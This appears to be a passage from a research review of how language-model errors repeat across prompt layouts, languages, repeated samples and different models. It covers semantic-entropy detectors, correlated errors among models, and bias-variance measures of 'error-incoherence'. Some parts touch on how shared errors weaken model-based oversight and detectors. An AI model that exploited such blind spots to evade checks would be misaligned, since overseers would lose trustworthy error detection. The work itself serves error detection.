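Even changes that leave the words and the answer format intact can alter a model's answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as capital letters, spacing, and whether a colon or a line break followed a label. They tried ten layouts for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were still sensitive to layout. When the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would put the other model ahead by at least two points.

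Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found similar problems in newer small models. One of their changes, moving the instruction away from the text to be classified, lowered accuracy for all five models on both short-text benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, from 75% to 28% at sorting news stories into four categories, where guessing would give 25%. The change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks.

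Across ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and the gap in accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark. With so few models, none of these values is clearly different from zero. The study therefore provides no evidence that consistency across prompts improves with size in this range, and it doesn't cover frontier models.

Some apparent inconsistency comes from the scoring. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on a science benchmark, accuracy appeared to fall from at least 70% to below 20% for all five main models. Their program looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. Most of the loss disappeared under a different scoring rule.

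A gap in accuracy sets a minimum on how many answers changed, since a fall from 75% to 28% means at least 47% of the questions went from right to wrong. The gap doesn't show how many wrong answers stayed the same, so we can't tell from these studies whether wrong answers are more sensitive to layout than right ones. An error caused by the layout should disappear when the layout changes, but there is no obvious reason why a false belief would.

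### The same question in several languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether larger models are more consistent across languages or only more accurate within each one. They gave models fill-in-the-blank facts in 17 languages, with about ten possible answers per fact, and compared how the model ranked those answers in each pair of languages. Their score gives most weight to the top of the ranking, so two languages with the same first choice for every fact score at least 63%, while random rankings would score about 16%.

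| BLOOM model | Average accuracy | Average consistency between languages |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million parameters | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| 1.1 billion | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 3 billion | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 27.8% | 26.3% |

Accuracy rose by about seven points and consistency by about three. Qi and colleagues conclude that size improves accuracy but not consistency, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

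It doesn't seem to hold for Gemma. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that consistency rose from 0.35 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 0.64 for the 12-billion one. The two studies use different measures, and Gemma is a much newer family, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Even so, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) finds that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still answer noticeably better in some languages than in others. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), repeated answers in one language agreed more than answers in different languages at every model size tested.

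High agreement can also come from a habit of giving one answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models in four languages how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions. These questions have no correct answer, yet GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 98% of the time. Grok and Qwen both did so 83% of the time. Qwen said yes about half the time, while Grok said yes to at most 17% of the questions in any language. If each model had kept its yes rates but voted independently in each language, Qwen's four votes would have agreed on only about 13% of the questions and Grok's on about 61%.

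#### Agreement on wrong answers

As with reworded questions, only pairs in which both answers are wrong can reveal consistent errors. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates these pairs from those with one or two right answers, to test whether a method improves consistency beyond its effect on accuracy. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it also judges correctly in another language. A model therefore doesn't score higher for being wrong in both languages, but the measure leaves out the claims that could reveal a consistent error.

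Qi and colleagues tested directly whether an error spreads between languages. They edited BLOOM-3B using only English so that it favoured false statements such as "Steve Jobs was employed by Microsoft". They then compared how strongly it favoured Microsoft over Apple in each language.

| Language | Consistency with English | Preference for Microsoft before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
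| English | | 7% | 63% |
| Spanish | 52% | 7% | 66% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 9% | 60% |
| Hungarian | 26% | 18% | 25% |
| Greek | 24% | 1% | 3% |

The false belief spread to the languages that already agreed with English and barely affected the others. Two further edits had similar results, except that Hungarian moved more, to 42% and 45%. These are only a few examples in one small model, but they show that a single error can produce the same wrong answer in several languages.

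Agreement between BLOOM's English and Spanish answers is weak evidence that they are right, because the model often makes the same errors in both languages. Agreement between English and Greek should be stronger evidence, because an English error is less likely to recur in Greek. If larger models share more knowledge between languages, as the Gemma results suggest, comparing their answers across languages may expose fewer mistakes.

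## Repeated sampling: how many errors are consistent, and do other models share them?

Resampling can expose an error only if the model's answers to the same question differ. Researchers have built error detectors that score each answer by how much the samples disagree and flag the answers with the most disagreement. The more errors a model repeats in every sample, the more these detectors miss. A second model could catch some of these repeated errors, unless it makes the same mistakes.

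### Where sampling catches errors

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy as an error detector in *Nature* in 2024. They drew ten answers per question from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings, the model's own rating of its answer, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations each scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

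The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, so errors showed no sign of becoming harder to detect in the larger models of that generation. The test included consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues took the method's success as a sign that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds of error at the time.

Sampling also worked well on a small recent model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the on-device model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence was about 99% whether it was right or wrong. No signal from a single answer had an AUROC above 0.68, and the best one, answer length, was no better than guessing on trivia. Agreement among five samples reached an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on grade-school mathematics.

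They then rejected every answer on which the samples disagreed by more than a threshold chosen on separate questions. On 103 factual questions, this raised accuracy from 43% to 83% but left only 28% of the questions answered.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 44 | 59 |
| Kept | 24 | 5 |
| Rejected | 20 | 54 |

The filter kept only 55% of the right answers, but it kept just 8% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. For this model, agreement was therefore strong evidence of correctness.

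Results were less favourable for two stronger models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and compared each answer with three further samples. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the models' stated confidence. All three samples repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

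With so few errors, these shares are very rough. Three samples are also a weak test of consistency. A wrong answer that a model gives 80% of the time has a 51% chance of appearing in all three samples, but only a 4% chance of appearing in all of fifteen.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues used the stricter test, which required all 15 samples to repeat the error. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA.

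Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors, as in the hypothetical pair of models that each made 100 consistent errors on 1,000 questions. A consistent answer from a larger model was still more likely to be right, provided that the larger model's right answers were at least as consistent as the smaller model's.

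Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each combination of model and dataset, they made two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
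| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Every detector did worse on consistent errors, but for semantic entropy this follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. A consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, so it ties with every fully consistent right answer and is rated more trustworthy than every other right answer. If 90% of the right answers are fully consistent, the AUROC is 0.9 × ½ = 0.45. The few scores above 0.5 are possible because the detector used ten samples instead of fifteen and may have weighted them by token probability.

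The low scores come from a test that contains only the errors semantic entropy cannot detect, so they do not show that the method is badly designed. When a test includes both kinds of error, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the errors. Averaged over the eight combinations, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones. If 20% of a model's errors are consistent, the overall AUROC would be 0.80, close to what Farquhar and colleagues found. If 60% are consistent, it would fall to 0.63.

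Whether an error counts as consistent or inconsistent can depend on chance. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gives an example in which Mistral-7B-Instruct had to name the town in southeast Wales that became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30 and gave the right answer, "Blaenavon", once. If the model's true rate of answering "Caerleon" is 29/30, the error would count as consistent in 60% of 15-sample runs and as inconsistent in the other 40%.

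### Wrong answers or wrong answer keys?

Some apparent consistent errors are right answers to questions with a wrong answer key. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives the example of an MMLU question about which biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things, could affect population growth. The keyed answer is "destruction of the ozone layer", although another option is a sudden fall in the animals' food supply. A model that gives the right answer every time will be marked as consistently wrong.

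Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key could produce the trend that Tan and colleagues found. As models improve, they give the correct answers to these questions more consistently and are marked wrong each time. If the key is wrong for 1% of the questions in a benchmark of 10,000, a perfect model would be marked as making 100 consistent errors and no inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human judgement and found one disagreement in 300 answers, but this check cannot reveal errors in the key because the grader only compares answers with the key.

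In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for flawed questions in samples from 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. On most benchmarks, flawed questions or answer keys explained more than half of the models' failures.

Most of these flaws were badly written or ambiguous questions rather than wrong keys. In the 14 text-only benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions for this reason and corrected the key for only 26. They expected models to disagree with each other on badly written questions and with the key on wrongly keyed ones. A badly written question could still produce a consistent error if a model always reads it differently from the person who wrote the key.

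Their benchmarks did not include SciQ or TriviaQA. In the small trivia audit by Meyer and colleagues, automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. After checking these by hand, the researchers changed four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's to right and excluded one disputed question for both models. Some of the corrected answers had been marked wrong only because they were phrased differently from the answer key, which the grader used by Tan and colleagues should handle. The key also had at least one error, listing ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight.

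Comparing two models gives a rough limit on how many consistent errors wrong answer keys can explain. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. If a key is wrong and both models reliably give the true answer, the question falls within this 9.6%, so such questions make up at most about a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. Wrong keys could explain more only if Llama often failed to give a true answer that Qwen gave every time, which seems unlikely for a model five times as large.

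The limit may be higher for stronger models, since wrong answer keys make up a larger share of their remaining errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. In the three printed examples, the models agree with each other but not with the key. One of these questions refers to a missing figure, and in another a typo has garbled the option marked correct. The paper describes the 107 questions as needing review because no independent clinician had checked them.

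### High agreement on difficult questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on much harder questions. They came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000 samples.

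Ding measured the rank correlation between sampling agreement and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings match, and 0 that they are unrelated. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was always some evidence of correctness, but never strong. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME (0.31–0.59) than on GPQA (0.20–0.38), as we would expect, since AIME questions have more possible answers.

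The next table shows the GPQA results, counting agreement of at least 80% as high. The last column follows from Ding's published rates.

| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Majority answer right, high agreement | Share of errors with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% | 39% |
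| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 71% |

High agreement across samples raised the chance of a right answer by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, but by only 4 points for GPT-4.1. The largest model gave the most consistent answers, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In these tests, agreement became a weaker sign of correctness and accuracy did not improve, whereas total errors fell with model size in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

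These figures are uncertain because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, with mean agreement of 0.89 compared with 0.82, and each was right 48% of the time. The difference in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to be reliable in this sample. Ding also notes that a minority of GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have incorrect answer keys.

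Newer models have since replaced these. A smaller test of three of them drew ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was again the most consistent model but was slightly less accurate than Sonnet (58% compared with 63%), a difference of only two or three answers out of 48.

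#### Agreement on a position

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options. The order is the same in every sample, so a model's tendency to avoid option D affects all 50 samples. To measure this, Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and drew 50 new samples each time. A model that chooses by content should give the same answer after each shuffle, even if the letter for that answer has changed.

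GPT-4.1 mini gave the same majority answer under all three orders of the answer options on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was placed there, although D was the right answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order. A model can therefore give one answer with high agreement under one order and a different answer under another.

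Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Position bias alone doesn't obviously explain the fall, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling. The fall could be partly chance, as the confidence intervals overlap, or the models might have seen the questions during training with the options in their original order.

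Models given long prompts show a related bias, relying too heavily on information from certain places in the text. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that majority voting made performance on such prompts worse because the samples repeated the same positional errors. The bias was stronger with longer prompts and smaller models. Moving the relevant passage might remove the bias, but resampling cannot.

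#### Agreement with reasoning switched on

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied models trained to reason before answering, which Ding did not. The study compared each Qwen3 model with itself, with reasoning switched on and off, drawing eight samples per problem. Differences in size or training therefore cannot affect the result.

Althoubi measured pairwise agreement among only the wrong answers. For example, if four of six wrong samples give 12 and two give 15, 7 of the 15 pairs match, so agreement is 0.47. The table gives the averages, first without and then with reasoning.

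| Benchmark | Type of answer | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | Open | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | Open | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. This could be because reasoning leaves only the harder problems unsolved, and errors on those are more alike. To check this, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both conditions. The result held in all nine comparisons with enough data.

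Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, majority voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning therefore made errors fewer and more consistent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out for voting.

Size had a different effect. Without reasoning, the larger model's wrong answers matched less often than the smaller model's on all five benchmarks, though some of the differences are tiny. With reasoning, the larger model's wrong answers matched less often on three benchmarks and more often on two. These comparisons cover different sets of missed problems, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between reasoning modes. Still, they suggest the pattern Tan and colleagues found on factual questions may not hold for mathematics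 and science problems that a model must work out.

### Do other models make the same mistakes?

A second model is a useful check if it tends to be right, or at least wrong in a different way, when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, they did so in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

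Models from the same developer made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even across developers. In one case, models from Google and Writer with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 20% and 10%, two unrelated models would match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Someone comparing their answers would still see these matches as shared errors.

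Wrong answer keys could also partly explain why more accurate models match more often when both miss a question. Suppose two models always give the same answer on wrongly keyed questions, and do so 55% of the time on other questions that both miss. If wrongly keyed questions make up 5% of those that two weak models both miss and 20% of those that two strong models both miss, the match rate would rise from 57% to 64%, even though the strong models' genuine errors were no more alike.

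Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They calculate how often two models would agree if each chose its answers at random according to its own probabilities, and call this c_obs. They compare it with c_exp, the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

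κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65% of them. If they agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher κ. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. Unlike the measure used by Kim and colleagues, κ also rises when two models give different wrong answers to the same questions, as long as they are both right on the same questions more often than chance.

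#### Can several models vote their way to the truth?

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether combining answers from several models improves accuracy. They took 25 samples from each of five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The questions had two possible answers and covered common sense, reading comprehension, forecasting and expert knowledge. They combined the 125 votes per question in five ways:

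| Rule | Answer it selects |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer |
| Highest confidence | The answer given with the highest stated confidence |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The answer with the most votes, weighted by stated confidence |
| Prediction-weighted vote | The answer with the most votes, weighted by how popular the models expect it to be |
| Surprisingly popular | The answer with more votes than the models predicted |

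The last rule can select the answer of an informed minority. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% answer "yes" and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know that it isn't, so they answer "no" and expect 80% to answer "yes". The average prediction for "no" is only 8%, but "no" gets 20% of the votes, so the rule correctly selects it.

No rule for combining samples consistently beat a single sample. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every rule performed at about chance. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so more randomness did not produce more diverse answers.

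The tests were too small to rule out modest gains. On 100 reading-comprehension questions, voting over a model's own samples raised accuracy from 74% to 80% for GPT-OSS-20B and changed it by about two points or less for the other models. The confidence intervals extended about eight to ten points on either side.

The expert questions were 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Every model's majority vote was right on less than 30% of them, while guessing would average 50%. This is partly because the exam's creators tested candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models failed. On yes-or-no questions, this favours cases where models tend to choose the wrong answer. It also favours questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers correctly appears to fail. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a consensus is wrong on ordinary questions. But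 it suggests that models share errors, because these five did worse than chance on questions selected using other models.

For mathematics, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH. On 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. Unrelated errors would rarely match on open-ended questions like these, so this is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a similar percentage would be on multiple-choice questions. However, the 53% could include problems whose answer key is wrong, and it is based on few problems, since each model's most common answer was wrong on only 4–26% of the 128.

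They argue that combining samples works in mathematics because an external checker can filter out wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Bay and Yearick's data, majority voting made a small model much more accurate on competition problems without any checker.

#### Agreement with nothing to agree about

To test whether models agree only because they learned the same facts, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Although there was no right answer, several pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

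They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from each model's overall preference for certain letters, so a shared preference for A can't explain the result by itself. The models must have reacted similarly to something in the strings, perhaps the letters in them. The test shows that two models can agree without any shared knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

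#### Why one study finds 60% and another 10%

Tan and colleagues report a 9.6% overlap and conclude that consistent errors are mostly specific to one model. This seems to conflict with these results because the studies count different things.

| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a shared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Both models are wrong | They choose the same option | 60% |
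| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models are wrong | They choose the same option | 42% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, MATH | More than one model is wrong | They converge on the same answer | 53% |
| Tan and colleagues | The first model makes a consistent error | The second consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |

The first three rows leave out questions that only one model gets wrong. Tan and colleagues include them and also require the second model to repeat the error in every sample. Suppose the second model is wrong on 40% of the first model's consistent errors, gives the same wrong answer as the first model in half of those cases, and repeats that shared answer in every sample half the time. The overlap would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, although the two models give the same wrong answer on 50% of the questions that both get wrong.

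In Ding's data, the share of errors that two models have in common depends heavily on the denominator. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 GPQA questions that both missed, or 71%. If GPT-4.1 missed about half of the full set of 46 questions, in line with its accuracy on the benchmark, those ten are only about 43% of its errors.

Someone who uses a second model to check the first needs to know how many of the first model's errors the second would repeat. The 60% is too high for this purpose, because it excludes errors that the second model would catch by answering correctly. The 9.6% is probably too low for a check that samples the second model only once, because it excludes errors that the second model makes often but not always.

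#### A different model or a better one?

The chance that two models make the same error depends on their accuracy as well as their similarity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this out for models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

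p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.3. Both then accept the same 3.7% of false claims, so the second model misses 37% of the first model's errors. A less similar second model, with ρ = 0.2, would miss 28%. A more accurate one that accepts only 5% of false claims, with ρ still at 0.3, would miss 25%.

In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, the correlation between the two models was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower for different-family pairs,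 but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Tan and colleagues found that a second model can help detect consistent errors. They ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.88, while adding one on Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, raised it to 0.87. Probes on models with 3 billion parameters raised it only to 0.84 or 0.85.

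## Splitting errors into systematic and random parts

Counting consistent errors requires a cut-off, and a model that answers "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30 may or may not count as consistent, depending on where the cut-off is set. An older statistical method needs no cut-off, because it splits each error into a systematic part and a random part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether more capable systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically.

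### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 12, 13 and 14 on three runs. The squared errors are 4, 9 and 16, with a mean of 9.67. The average answer, 13, is off by 3, and this systematic part, the bias, contributes 3² = 9. The remaining 0.67 is the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. In general,

error = bias² + variance

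Statisticians usually estimate the two parts by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and repeat the question, so the variance measures how much its answers change between runs. They call the variance's share of the total the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The sums run over all questions. A score of 0 means the model repeats every error exactly, and a score of 1 means its errors scatter around the right answer. In the example, the score is 0.67 / 9.67 = 0.07, so the error is almost entirely systematic.

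To measure error-incoherence in computer code, Hägele and colleagues used SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and scored each software test 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is therefore roughly the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another.

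### Longer reasoning, larger models

Besides SWE-bench, the study used multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU and a set of safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 series up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten sets of example questions in the prompt, with three samples for each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as that of random sampling.

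The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer, across all the tasks. Longer reasoning is partly a sign of a harder question, so they also split each question's samples into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. A model might reason for longer because it is already switching between answers. A short argument may also be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Giving models a larger reasoning budget instead slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

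The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this trend noisy. On the hardest questions, bias and variance both shrank, but variance shrank more slowly. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions.

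Wrong answer keys may explain part of the fall on easy questions. When the key is wrong, a large model that consistently gives the right answer is marked wrong every time, which counts as pure bias. As the model's real mistakes disappear, these cases make up more of its measured error.

#### An artificial optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions and compared where it finished with the true lowest point. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

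The experiment is weak evidence about repeated answers to a question. These models always gave their most likely output, so the variance comes from the different starting positions, not from random sampling. The optimiser they copied also takes steps of a fixed length, so it overshoots the lowest point and ends up somewhere around it. Even a perfect copy's error would probably be mostly variance.

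#### Averaging several answers

Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini assign a probability to each option of a GPQA question, sampled it 320 times per question, and averaged the samples in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Majority voting doesn't remove bias either. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) applies the same decomposition to models that judge answers, and suggests that repeated judgements cannot remove systematic preferences, such as favouring the model's own work or the option shown first.

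### Right eight times out of nine

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. They start with the case where each sample is a single letter, as it was for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

Hägele and colleagues define the loss of such a sample as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right option. A right letter gives that option a probability of 1, so the loss is 0. A wrong letter gives it a probability of 0, which would make the loss infinite, so they replace zeros with about 10⁻¹², which gives a loss of L = 27.6. Let p_gold be the share of samples with the right answer and p_mode the share with the most common answer.

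- A share 1 − p_gold of the samples is wrong, and each of them costs L, so the error is about (1 − p_gold)L.
- To find the model's average answer, Hägele and colleagues average the logarithms of each option's probabilities and rescale the result to sum to one. Because L is so large, the most common answer ends up with almost all of the probability. The right answer is left with about e^(−(p_mode − p_gold)L), so the squared bias is about (p_mode − p_gold)L.
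- The variance is the difference between the two, or about (1 − p_mode)L.

Dividing the variance by the error gives

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − p_mode) / (1 − p_gold)

If the most common answer is right, p_mode equals p_gold and the score is about 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. If six samples answer Sydney, three answer Canberra (the correct answer) and one answers Melbourne, the score is 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57. If six had answered Canberra and three Sydney, the score would be 1.

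Graham and colleagues ran the original study's code on four invented sets of nine votes.

| Votes for the right answer | Votes for wrong answers | Votes that differ from the most common answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 and 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0.940 |

The models in the first two rows change their answers equally often and have the same variance. Their scores differ because the second model also has a large bias, which makes variance a smaller share of its error. A version of the measure based on squared errors gives 0.89 and 0.11 for the same votes, so the difference is not caused by replacing the zeros with 10⁻¹².

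A score of 1.0 still reasonably describes the first model's errors, since the model made one mistake and asking again would probably have corrected it. The score would be misleading as a description of the model itself, because a model that is right eight times out of nine is not erratic.

#### A larger share of a smaller error

Over a whole benchmark, error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions ten times.

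| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered correctly | 30 | 75 |
| Questions answered correctly 7 times out of 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Questions always given the same wrong answer | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong samples, out of 1,000 | 420 | 110 |
| Samples that differ from the most common answer | 120 | 60 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The large model gives contradictory answers half as often, yet its error-incoherence is almost twice as high. Most of the consistent errors are gone, so random errors make up a larger share of the rest.

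To see whether this happens with real models, Graham and colleagues reanalysed the samples from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. They used four other measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the answers spread over the options |
| Self-disagreement | How often two samples for the same question differ |
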